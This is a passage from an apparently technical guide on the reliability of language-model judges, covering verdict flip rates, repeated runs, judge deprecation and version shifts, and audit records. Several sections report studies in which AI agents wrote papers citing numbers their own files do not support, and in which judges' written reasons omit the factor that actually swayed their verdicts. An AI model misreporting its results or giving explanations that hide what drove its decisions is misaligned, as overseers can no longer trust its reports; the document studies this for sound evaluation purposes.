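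The rates varied widely around the average. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 pairs. The answers were all good and deliberately close in quality, so a team with more varied answers should see fewer changes. The order of the answers was also random in each trial, so position bias may have caused some of the changes.

At temperature zero, the averages fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper attributes what remained to the provider's systems, but position bias would account for some of it if the order of the answers still varied.

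The same judges also scored each answer 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a single score could be off by a point. The average gap between two answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. A team would need about 22 scores for each answer to tell a gap of 0.36 from zero.

Setting the temperature to zero steadies some judges' scores much more than others'. Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, had five models score a company chatbot's answers between 0 and 1, ten times at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature 0. The lower temperature removed nearly all the variation for Gemini 2.5 Flash and reduced it for two GPT models, but it made little difference for two Claude models. Scores for completeness varied most. Claude Haiku 4.5's completeness scores varied more at temperature 0 than at 1, although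 it was by far the steadiest judge in Ayyagari's study. The two studies used different tasks and possibly different servers, so a team can't assume a judge that is steady on one task will be steady on another.

### What repetition can improve

If a judge calls an answer "correct" in 70% of runs and "incorrect" in the other 30%, two single runs differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. A majority vote over five runs returns "incorrect" when at least three of them do, which happens 16.3% of the time. Two separate five-run votes therefore differ 2 × 0.163 × 0.837 = 27% of the time.

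How quickly repetition helps depends on how evenly the judge is split. The table shows how often two majorities differ when the judge gives the less common verdict 10%, 30% or 45% of the time:

| Runs in each majority | 10% | 30% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 42% | 50% |
| 3 | 5% | 34% | 49% |
| 5 | 2% | 27% | 48% |
| 11 | Under 0.1% | 14% | 46% |
| 21 | Under 0.1% | 5% | 44% |

A few runs are enough for items in the first column. For items in the last column, the majority verdict is still nearly random after 21 runs, so it makes more sense to record a tie or ask a person. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found the same pattern in real verdicts. On average, three runs gave a 90% chance of matching the majority verdict from 50 runs, and 11 runs gave a 95% chance. For the 15 least stable pairs, a 90% chance took 15 runs, and even 50 runs were not enough for 95%.

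Combining whole rankings can also help. Zhu and Zhang simulated adding up each solution's positions over several rankings of ten solutions. Two single rankings were identical about 80% of the time. Two combined rankings were identical 94% of the time when each combined three rankings, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine. But this works only if the judge tends to rank some solutions above others. In a simulation based on their nearly tied groups of four, even 500 samples per judgment never met the required correlation, partly because a third of the groups contained exact ties.

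A majority vote returns the judge's usual verdict more often than a single run does, even when that verdict is wrong. If the judge accepts an incorrect answer 70% of the time, a single run is right 30% of the time, and a majority vote over 21 runs is right only 3% of the time, as the jury theorem predicts. Majority voting raised accuracy in Haldar and Hockenmaier's test because, on the items where verdicts varied, the more common verdict was right more often than not.

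Zhu and Zhang's last experiment shows that a judge can repeat the same wrong verdict consistently. They inserted known errors into solutions and had a judge rank each correct solution among nine faulty ones four times. The judge put the correct and the faulty solution in the same order all four times for 746 of 765 pairs. Yet for one kind of large error, in which a number was off by one, it ranked the correct solution higher in only a third of 36 judgments. Repeating a comparison with the answers presented in the same order also does not remove position bias, and the judges in Norman and colleagues' study were repeatable but biased.

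### How many runs to do and report

A team can start by running its judge twice on about 300 typical items, with any caching turned off because a stored reply would always match. If the verdict changes on 15 of them, the measured flip rate is 5%, and the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%.

For a total score or a ranking, one run per item is usually enough if the flip rate is low and the team can add more prompts. If the set of prompts is fixed, extra runs are the only way to reduce the remaining noise. Ayyagari recommends doing at least five runs for any published leaderboard and treating neighbouring entries as tied when their order isn't statistically clear.

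Individual verdicts need more care. The judge can be run three times on every item, then eight more times on items where the three verdicts disagree. For 1,000 items, of which 100 split, that takes 3,800 calls, compared with 11,000 for running every item 11 times. The first stage will miss some unstable items, because a judge that gives one verdict 70% of the time and the other 30% will still give three matching verdicts 37% of the time. Even after five matching verdicts, the judge could still give the other verdict up to 45% of the time, and after ten, up to 26% of the time.

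The team has to fix the number of runs and the rule for combining them before it sees any verdicts, and it has to keep every verdict. Zhu and Zhang warn against repeating a request until the runs agree, or dropping runs that disagree, because the result then depends on when the team chose to stop.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* recommends at least 10 runs at temperature zero with the answers in random order, 20 for published research and 50 for decisions such as whether to release a model. These numbers come from tests of two small judges on closely matched answers, and that many runs would be wasteful for a judge as consistent as Haiku was in Ayyagari's comparisons.

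A report should give the number of runs, the temperature, the reasoning allowance, the order of the answers and the rule for combining verdicts. It should also define the flip rate, since the chance that two runs disagree can be almost twice the share of minority verdicts. Ayyagari suggests adding the share of items whose verdict changed at least once. This share can be compared only between studies with the same number of runs, because more runs reveal more unstable items. Publishing the verdict from every run lets readers calculate any of these figures.

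## When the judge model changes or is withdrawn

A team can repeat a verdict only while the judge model still runs somewhere, and the companies that host judge models keep updating and retiring them. Careful teams specify a snapshot (a fixed, dated version such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14) because a name without a date can later refer to a different version, but they can't use the snapshot once the company retires it.

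### Judges that nobody can call any more

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would shut down two GPT-4 snapshots used in well-known benchmarks, and it has since set dates for many more models:

| Model | Shutdown date | Use in evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 | Baseline in the original Arena-Hard |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March 2026 | Judge in the original Arena-Hard; judge and baseline in AlpacaEval 2 |
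| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 December 2026 | GPT-5 scored answers in the self-preference test of 20 models |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their mini versions | 14 January 2027 | GPT-4.1 grades HealthBench; the others were judges in several studies above |

A later email from OpenAI gave October 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-1106-preview, but a developer pointed out in the company's forum thread *Deprecation notice* that the model was already unavailable. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less, but it gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown.

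Losing the judge model damages a benchmark more than losing the baseline model. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used gpt-4-1106-preview to compare each model's answers to 500 prompts with those of gpt-4-0314. The baseline answers are text, so anyone with a copy can still use them without gpt-4-0314. But the judge has to read every new answer, so without the judge nobody can add a model to the original ranking or re-run the verdicts.

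Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) used gpt-4-1106-preview as both judge and baseline in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They calculated length-corrected scores from stored verdicts on more than 120 models. Researchers can still do that kind of analysis without access to the judge, but they can't score a new model.

A substitute judge keeps a benchmark usable but changes its scores. Dubois and colleagues ranked five models with three different judges and got the same order each time, but Mistral Large's win rate was 33% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 28% with Claude 3 Opus and 46% with Mistral Large itself. Those five models were fairly far apart. When Li and colleagues ranked 20 models, the correlation between their ranking and Arena's was 0.93 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus.

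HealthBench will have the same problem in January. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 does the scoring and agrees with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other. A replacement may not. OpenAI recommends that GPT-4.1 users move to GPT-6 Luna, which agreed with Arena users far less than the other four judges did in Han and Kim's study, although they tested it with its reasoning turned off.

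A team can also lose the service that runs its judge. OpenAI's Evals platform let customers define tests and keep the results on OpenAI's site. OpenAI scheduled it to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and shut down on 30 November. OpenAI's reusable prompts, which could hold a judge's instructions, were due to shut down the same day. OpenAI directs customers to Promptfoo, a tool that stores tests in a file alongside the team's code.

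### Severity and version changes

Other companies' models disappear too. One became unavailable during the experiment in *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), which ran on Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from several companies. Each judge scored every essay three times. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, from 0 to 1,000. Only 11 scored the 1,400 English essays that followed, because the provider had classed Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and cut off Sunkavalli's access.

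Severity is how harshly a judge marks overall, measured here as the average difference between its scores and people's. On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B scored an average of 30 points higher than people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points lower, a spread of 219 points. Every judge's scores still correlated with people's at 0.47 to 0.56, because correlation ignores a constant difference. On the English essays, the judges' averages were spread over 15–33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. After adjusting for the wider spread expected from eleven judges than from two people, the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

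The panel included five changes of version. The table shows how each one moved the average ENEM score, along with agreement with people, measured by a kappa that counts large differences more heavily:

| Old and new judge | Change in average score | Kappa, old judge | Kappa, new judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
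| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

All five changes in score were too large to be due to chance. Agreement with people also changed in every case except Llama's, although Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would shift. The two Sonnet upgrades moved scores in opposite directions, so a team can't predict the next shift from the last one.

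These shifts matter most when someone uses the score itself. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, equally good essays would appear 133 points worse in the second year. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, taking the human scores as correct. Adjusting its scores by its average error on 100 human-scored essays cut wrong fails to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

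Sunkavalli also tested whether severity affects which judge looks best, by ranking the judges by kappa, then subtracting each judge's severity from its scores and ranking them again. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, and chance alone could produce one of 0.107. The test could have missed reversals smaller than about 0.11. It also ranked judges rather than candidate models, so it doesn't show that a ranking of candidate models would stay the same with a different judge.

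### Probe items

To detect changes during the experiment, Sunkavalli had every judge score the same 12 essays at temperature zero at the start, between collection days and at the end. A shift in these scores would have stopped the study. The only alarm came when Bedrock refused all 12 requests to Sonnet 4. Any request to the model would have revealed this, so the check was never tested on a model that had changed without notice.

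Measuring a change in severity takes more items. If both versions score the same essays, differences in quality between essays cancel out, and only the change in each essay's score matters. Suppose these changes have a standard deviation of 50 points. With 20 essays, the standard error of the average change is 50/√20, or about 11 points. A shift of 133 points is unmistakable, but a shift of 19 is only 1.7 standard errors, which chance could produce. With 100 essays, the standard error is 5 points, so a shift of 19 is nearly four standard errors. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but the Opus change needed about 100.

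### When items change places

If a new judge lowered every score by the same amount, a team could add the difference back. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether this works with three families of open models scoring machine-learning research proposals. Each version scored the proposals twice, so the researchers could separate the effect of a new version from the ordinary variation of a single judge. The table shows how much of the top 30% of proposals changed:

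| Old and new judge | Same version, run twice | Old version against new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | 27% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 and 4 | 18% | 52% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 | 20% | 34% |

(The first column averages the two versions. The paper's main results give 37%, 39% and 59% for the second, perhaps because they count proposals or break ties differently.)

Gemma's average score barely changed because the new version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. No single adjustment can correct for that. Of the six judges, Gemma 4 correlated best with expert reviewers' scores, at 0.59 compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. Switching to a better judge can therefore still make old and new scores impossible to compare.

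Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote a specific explanation for each. Rewording the prompt restored some variation, but changing the temperature did not. A team that looked only at the average score would have concluded that the new judge was slightly more lenient.

Newer judges aren't reliably stricter or better. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 on the same kind of proposals, while DeepSeek's Pro model was more lenient than its Flash model. Yang and colleagues found only one clear gain between neighbouring judges in their tests, from the 1.7-billion to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, and none between successive MiniMax releases. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of models that judge search results, warns that a prompt validated on one version may not work as well on the next, because the newer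 version can get items wrong that the older one got right.

Replacing a judge with one from another family tends to change the rankings more. Across 12 such pairs, Zhang and Yang found a median tau of 0.30 between the two judges' rankings, and between 40% and 77% of the top group changed.

### How to replace a judge

The team needs an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled outputs. It should come from the team's own material and include plenty of both good and bad outputs. Before the shutdown date, the team runs the old judge on the set several times and saves the verdicts, since it can't collect them afterwards. It then runs the new judge on the same items with the prompt it plans to use, because a judge's severity depends on the prompt. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, some judges' severity moved by more than half a standard deviation of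 the human scores.

Zhang and Yang propose three checks, in this order:

| Check on the anchor set | Result that signals a problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell items apart? | Over half the scores are identical, or good and flawed items score almost the same | Don't use it |
| Has the order changed? | Old and new rankings agree less than two runs of either judge do | Re-score old items, or keep the old judge |
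| Has only the level changed? | More than 10% of items cross the pass mark | Adjust the scores |

They chose these thresholds after seeing some of their data, and they don't apply the second check consistently. On the anchor set, tau was 0.85 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between repeated runs of each. Under the rule in the table, this is a change in order, but they treat it as a change in level. The order changed by more than ordinary variation in all four replacements for which they measured it, so re-scoring is the safer default.

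A small anchor set can also understate a change. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5% of the 48 anchors crossed the pass mark, but 33% of 220 other proposals did. Adjusting the scores with the anchors reduced the 33% to 19%.

Suppose a team tracks how many of a support assistant's answers are correct, using 5,000 answers a month, and its judge is about to disappear. People have labelled 200 anchor answers, of which 120 are correct:

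| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 108 of 120 | 102 of 120 |
| Incorrect answers accepted | 24 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| All answers accepted | 66% | 55% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The new judge is right 174 times out of 200, compared with 164 for the old judge, but it scores the same answers 11 points lower. In November, the old judge accepted 66% of the assistant's answers. The team then updated the assistant, and in December the new judge accepted 62%. A chart joining the two percentages shows a fall of 4 points.

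Adding the 11 points back turns this into a rise of 7, but the shift is 11 points only when 60% of the answers are correct. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this problem. It gives 60% for November and (0.62 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1), or about 69%, for December. The assistant seems to have improved by 9 points, but with only 200 anchors this estimate could be off by about 10 points either way, so it may not have improved at all.

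If the team has kept November's answers, it can make the comparison much more precise by running the new judge on them. Suppose the new judge accepts 55%. The raw score has risen by 7 points, give or take 2, and the old judge's errors no longer affect the comparison. Dividing by 0.75, the new judge's Youden's J, gives a rise of about 9 points in the share of correct answers. This assumes that the new judge's error rates are the same for both versions of the assistant, which Fiedler's results show isn't always true. For a longer history, the team can re-score a random 1,000 answers from each month, which gives each month's raw score to within about 3 points.

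If the old answers are gone, the team should mark a break in the series. It can publish both judges' scores for one month while both are available, leave a gap in the chart, and avoid reporting any change across the gap.

### Open judges and closed ones

A team that downloads an open-weight model can keep its judge indefinitely. Zhang and Yang recorded a hash for each of their open judges, a short code that identifies the exact version of the files. They couldn't do this for the GPT snapshots, because OpenAI could change how it runs a model without changing the model's name. A team that rents an open model also depends on the host, as Sunkavalli did when using Llama and Qwen through Bedrock. Even when a team keeps the files, differences in servers and software can change the verdicts.

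However, an open judge may be less accurate than a proprietary one. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B was the weakest of four judges for Arena-Hard, and that its ranking correlated with Arena's at 0.71. The gap now depends on the task. In Norman and colleagues' comparison, the open model GPT-oss 120B was among the best judges on RewardBench but well behind the leaders on JudgeBench. On Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays, the two Llama models had the highest kappas of the 12 judges.

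An open judge is the better choice for scores that have to stay comparable for years, provided it does well enough on the anchor set. For a one-time decision, such as which version to release this week, accuracy matters more than whether the judge will still exist next year. A team that wants both accuracy and comparability can use a closed judge for its main verdicts and have a stored open judge score a sample each month. If the closed judge's scores jump when its version changes and the open judge's don't, the closed judge's new version is probably the cause. But a much weaker open judge will miss small changes in the assistant, so a steady score from it doesn't prove that the assistant stayed the same.

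## Checking past verdicts from the records

When a provider withdraws a judge, nobody can repeat its verdicts, but an outsider can still check many of them if the team kept the right records. Five checks are possible. The table lists them from weakest to strongest:

| Check | Records needed | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the totals | Every verdict, the scoring code, and the rules for ties and missing verdicts | Arithmetic mistakes and missing items |
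| Parse the raw replies again | The judge's complete replies | Verdicts that the program misread or filled in |
| Re-run the same judge | The whole prompts, the settings and the exact model, if it still runs | Verdicts that don't repeat, and records that don't match the judge |
| Re-judge with another model | The items, sources and rubric | Results that depend on the choice of judge |
| Have people check a random sample | The items, sources and instructions | The share of verdicts that are wrong |

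Recomputing totals can reveal mistakes, sometimes from the published numbers alone, even though it takes every verdict as given. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) reports that a vote by Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 74.3% of 100 problems, which is impossible because each problem counts for a whole percentage point. Among sets of 100 problems or fewer, the largest that can produce a rounded 74.3% has 74 problems, with 55 right. The paper's breakdown by difficulty implies 74 right out of 100.

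Other mistakes leave the totals intact. A program that searches each reply for the word "correct" also finds it inside "incorrect", so it accepts answers that the judge rejected. Anyone with the raw replies can catch this by writing a new parser and comparing the results.

A re-run rarely matches every stored verdict, so an outsider has to compare the number of changes with the judge's flip rate. If that rate is 5% but 60 of 300 verdicts (20%) change, the model, prompt or settings probably differ from those in the record.

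The last two checks use another model or a person in place of the original judge. Checking with another model can show whether the result depends on the judge, but only the human check estimates how many verdicts are wrong. The human check won't catch a mistake in adding up the verdicts, so an auditor should do the simpler checks as well.

### The audit record

A full record contains the following:

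| Part | What to store |
|---|---|
| Items | Every question, answer and source that the judge saw, and which candidate wrote each answer |
| Judge | The exact snapshot name, or a hash of the weights, and the company that hosted the model |
| Date | The time of each request |
| Settings | Temperature, seed, token limit, reasoning allowance, caching and software versions |
| Prompt | The whole text sent, including the rubric and the order of the answers |
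| Raw output | The complete reply, including refusals and replies that hit the token limit |
| Parsing | The parser's code, whether it could read each reply, any retries, and any fallback verdict it entered |
| Intermediate verdicts | The verdict from every run, answer order, panel member and debate round |
| Votes | Every sample and the answer extracted from it, not only the winner |
| Discarded work | Abandoned runs, dropped judges and rejected prompts, with the reasons |
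| Scoring | The code, the rules for ties and missing verdicts, the human labels and any correction |

Suppose a team samples 40 answers and stores only the result of the vote, "18, with a vote share of 0.65". Nobody can tell from this record whether the other 14 samples agreed on a different answer, contained no readable answer, or gave 18 in another form, such as "18.0".

Discarded attempts matter because the best of several attempts is partly the luckiest. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites evidence that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release and published the best. Variants of one model tend to make the same errors, so 27 of them offer fewer chances for luck than 27 unrelated models would. In the paper's scenarios, they count as 5 to 19 independent tries when setting the threshold that the winner's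 lead has to pass. An outsider who sees only the winner can't work out this threshold, because it depends on the number of variants and how similar they were. The same problem arises if a team tries ten judge prompts and reports the one under which its own system wins.

Storing the records costs little, since 10,000 verdicts at 10 kilobytes each take up about 100 megabytes. If the team can't publish everything, because prompts contain personal data or test questions that lose their value once public, it can publish the verdicts and give an auditor the rest in confidence. If it also publishes a hash of the whole record on the day of the run, as Han and Kim did with their protocol, the auditor can confirm that nobody has altered the files since.

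### A debate without its replies

Yang and colleagues divide a judge's reliability into four measurable parts: validity, resistance to bias, independence of votes and auditability. They measure auditability by whether the record shows which replies the program could read, what it did with the others, and what the intermediate verdicts were. Their own debate experiment, described at the start, stored only the intermediate and final verdicts.

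The debates produced the largest changes in verdicts of any multi-judge method in the study. When the small model Qwen3-1.7B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1 over 419 pairs of answers, the final verdicts were 31.7 percentage points more accurate than the first-round ones. Debates between similar judges improved accuracy by 0.5 to 5 points.

Some of this gain may come from how the program handled replies it couldn't read. In the first round it recorded them as "A", and in later rounds it kept the previous verdict. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of pairs, but the program can't read 40% of its first-round replies. Since "A" is right about half the time, first-round accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. If the program can read every reply in the next round, accuracy rises to 90% even though the judge's answers are the same. The stored verdicts put only a loose limit on this effect, since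 the number of unreadable first-round replies can't exceed the number of first-round "A" verdicts.

The study's other results also give little reason to use debate. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% together, while GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% on its own. Yang and colleagues call the debate results suggestive and advise researchers to store the raw replies, the parser's status and every intermediate vote before interpreting a change in the final score.

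### A second judge for the same research reports

*Into the Unknown* left a much fuller record, which made it possible to re-grade part of the test. Nine AI agents each wrote one follow-up paper to each of 15 published studies, and GPT-6 Astra graded each of the 135 papers four times against a list of yes-or-no criteria. The list began with integrity criteria, such as whether the reported numbers match the agent's own result files. The organisers published all 540 judgments with the judge's reasons and pointers to evidence, along with the agents' files in the form given to the judge.

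Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, first used these records to measure repeatability. All four gradings agreed on 90.0% of the criteria, and the overall integrity verdict varied between gradings for 11 of the 135 papers. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with the official prompt, rubric and grading code:

| | Official judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
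| Papers that passed on integrity | 6 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Integrity criteria failed, OpenAI's agents | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Integrity criteria failed, Anthropic's agents | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Integrity criteria failed, open-weight agents | 27.6% | 23.9% |

The order of the three groups stayed the same, but the pass rate doubled. The judges agreed on 82.3% of individual criteria (a kappa of 0.51) and on the integrity verdict for 22 of the 30 papers (a kappa of about 0.39). A paper passes only if it meets every integrity criterion, about 18 on average, so a changed verdict on one criterion can reverse the paper's result.

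Opus differed most from the official judge when grading Anthropic's agents, which might suggest self-preference, but the differences between groups could be due to chance. It also ran in different software with different access to files, so the model may not be the only cause of the leniency. Opus graded 26 of the papers only once, though both judges were much more consistent with themselves than with each other. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not determine the correct verdicts for the 438 criteria on which the judges disagreed, so nobody knows which judge was more accurate. Anyone publishing a pass rate from a benchmark like this should name the judge next to it.

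Alfaqeeh and colleagues also used the published files to check the papers themselves. They examined 211 reported results by hand and found 53 that the files did not support. The numbers for 47 of these did appear in the files, but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. One paper gave an encoder's result as 0.1000. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match is a configuration setting. An auditor who only searches for the number would accept nearly all such errors. The record therefore has to show which run produced each number, and the same applies to a score built from a judge's verdicts.

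### Whether a written reason explains the verdict

Many judges write a reason for each verdict, which an auditor might take as a record of why the judge decided that way. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this by giving six judges information that should not have mattered. In each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts, they labelled one text as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

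The table shows how far the swap moved the judges' choices towards the text labelled 2025, and how often their reasons mentioned the date:

| Judge | Factual: shift (points) | Factual: date mentioned | Creative: shift (points) | Creative: date mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
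| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, moved by 71 points on the creative texts and never mentioned the date. Preferring a recent answer to a factual question can be sensible, but the judge should then give recency as its reason. In a similar experiment, *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that the judges' stated reasons instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness.

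These are older models, and the reply format may have made their reasons less informative. The judges had to give a verdict and then a concise reason, so the reason probably came too late to influence the verdict.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether labels change the reasons judges give for their verdicts. They showed judges pairs of summaries, one by a language model and one by an older program, with the sources unlabelled, correctly labelled or falsely labelled. For pairs on which the verdict stayed the same, they found that false labels substantially shifted the wording of the explanation towards the label.

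Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the judge first writes notes on each criterion and quotes passages from the source. The judge cannot then change the notes, and must score the summaries from them alone before ranking. The researchers report that this made both verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to labels. An auditor can also check whether the quoted passages exist and support the notes. If the scoring step runs in a new conversation that contains only the notes, nothing else about the summaries can affect the score, although a label may still have influenced the notes.

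A reason is most useful to an auditor when it makes a claim that can be checked against the records. In *Into the Unknown*, the judge failed one paper for reporting 400 training epochs when the logs showed 320, which anyone can check by opening the logs. A reason like "clearer and more complete" can't be checked this way. Even an accurate reason may not be what produced the verdict. To find out whether a particular factor produced it, the auditor has to change that factor and run the judge again, which is impossible once the judge is no longer available.

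### The reasons behind a vote

A majority vote has no single line of reasoning behind it. If 26 of 40 sampled responses give the answer 18, their reasoning may differ, and some of it may be faulty. Publishing the clearest response as the explanation for the verdict would therefore be misleading. An auditor can still confirm exactly why 18 won by recounting the stored answers.

Mehta tested whether the reasoning in each sample affected its answer. Four models solved 100 grade-school maths problems with 1, 5 and 20 samples each, and also answered each problem without reasoning. A sample counted as faithful if its answer differed from the one given without reasoning. The table shows the share of faithful samples:

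| Model | 1 sample | 5 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

GPT-5.2 gave the same answer with and without reasoning about half the time. Its reasoning could still be correct in those cases, since a model may be able to do an easy sum at once and also set out the steps correctly. The measure tests whether the reasoning changed the answer, which is only part of what an auditor wants to know. It therefore counts a sample as faithful even when bad reasoning replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

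The score is an average over single samples, so taking more of them should change it only by chance. Yet Claude's score more than tripled. A fault in collecting or reading the answers could explain this, because a misread answer would usually count as a changed one. This is more likely than Mehta's suggestion that the model overthinks when it has to produce several lines of reasoning, since the model generated each sample separately and couldn't react to the others. Mehta published the code and data, so someone else could check for such a fault.

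### Auditing a sample by hand

Suppose a team has stored 10,000 verdicts. An outsider picks 200 at random, people label those items without seeing the verdicts, and 12 of the verdicts turn out to be wrong. The estimated error rate p is 12/200, or 6%. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate, where n is the number of items checked and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

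The estimated error rate is about 3.5% to 10%, so probably 350 to 1,000 of the 10,000 verdicts are wrong. If the team had promised an error rate of 5%, this audit would not refute it, because a judge with that rate would make 12 or more errors in 200 verdicts about 30% of the time. Checking 800 verdicts and finding the same share of errors would narrow the range to 4.6–7.9%. If the outsider found no errors in 200, the true rate would probably be below 1.5%.

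The outsider should choose the sample after the team has handed over the complete record, so the team can't alter the verdicts that people will check. A random sample may contain too few verdicts of a rare kind, so the outsider can sample each kind separately. If the judge accepted 9,000 answers and rejected 1,000, the outsider can check 100 of each. Suppose 4 of the checked acceptances and 20 of the checked rejections are wrong. Weighting each error rate by its share of all verdicts gives an overall rate of 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%, compared with 12% in the combined sample. Alfaqeeh and colleagues weighted their hand-checked numbers in the same way.

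The people checking the verdicts can also make mistakes. When one of Alfaqeeh and colleagues' two annotators relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, 5 labels changed. Some of the 12 apparent errors may therefore be the checkers' mistakes, and a second person should review them. That person should also recheck some of the other 188 verdicts, because rechecking only the 12 can lower the measured error rate but not raise it. A model is a poor substitute for the second person, as Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers when given the same instructions and evidence as the annotators.

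### Leaderboards with partial records

Arena publishes the code that calculates its rankings and, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, "a fraction of the data". Arena says this lets anyone audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can use the released data to check how the code works and whether it gives a similar ranking, but they would need all the votes used in the published scores to reproduce them.

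The outsider would also need the votes that Arena excluded. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that removing repeated prompts eliminates about 10% of votes. Arena also uses a language model to label conversations in which users try to find out which model they are talking to, and excludes the votes from those conversations. A ranking based on human votes therefore depends partly on a model's verdicts, which nobody can check without the excluded conversations.

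The changelog shows when the rules changed. On 12 October 2026, Arena began using a model judge instead of fixed rules to detect AI agents' failed computer commands. It also began counting failures per command instead of measuring how long an agent took to recover. Many models' scores changed, and Arena promised to publish recalculated older scores "soon". In a July entry, Arena reported that Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards now used only votes from 1 July onwards, but did not explain why. An outsider would need the votes, code and filter results from a given day to reproduce a score as it stood then.

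The first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their scores on fixed benchmarks, has since closed. Its page loaded the table separately, so the copies in web archives contain no scores, and Yang and Chen couldn't confirm what the page had displayed. They could still recalculate the ranking from stored results, and their top 20 matched the order given by the official scores exactly (a tau of 1). They also tested whether each model's lead over the next was statistically significant, which the page never showed, and found that 391 of 394 leads were too small. Operators should save each published table as a dated file, and those that use a judge model should save its verdicts too.

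### Which model produced a stored verdict

The model name in a record shows which model the team asked for, but a different one may have answered. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the services offering Llama models deviated from the original weights. *AEX* (2026) cites another audit that found 17 unofficial services in 187 research papers. These services claim to be compatible with companies' official ones.

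The evidence is best for open models, because an auditor who has the weights and the whole prompt can calculate how likely the model was to produce each word of a stored reply. If the reply contains words that the model would almost never produce, another model or prompt probably produced it. A good match proves less, since a related model might have written the same reply, and a bare "A" could have come from any model. If the team used deterministic software, the auditor can also try to regenerate the reply on the same set-up. An exact match over several hundred words is strong evidence that the reply came from the recorded model and prompt.

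*API-TAIL* (2026) explains why it is harder to check which model produced a reply when someone else hosts the model. The host may use its own temperature, hidden instructions or software without documenting them, and these can make the right model look like the wrong one. A dishonest host can also send only a small share of requests to a cheaper model, so that most replies still come from the right one.

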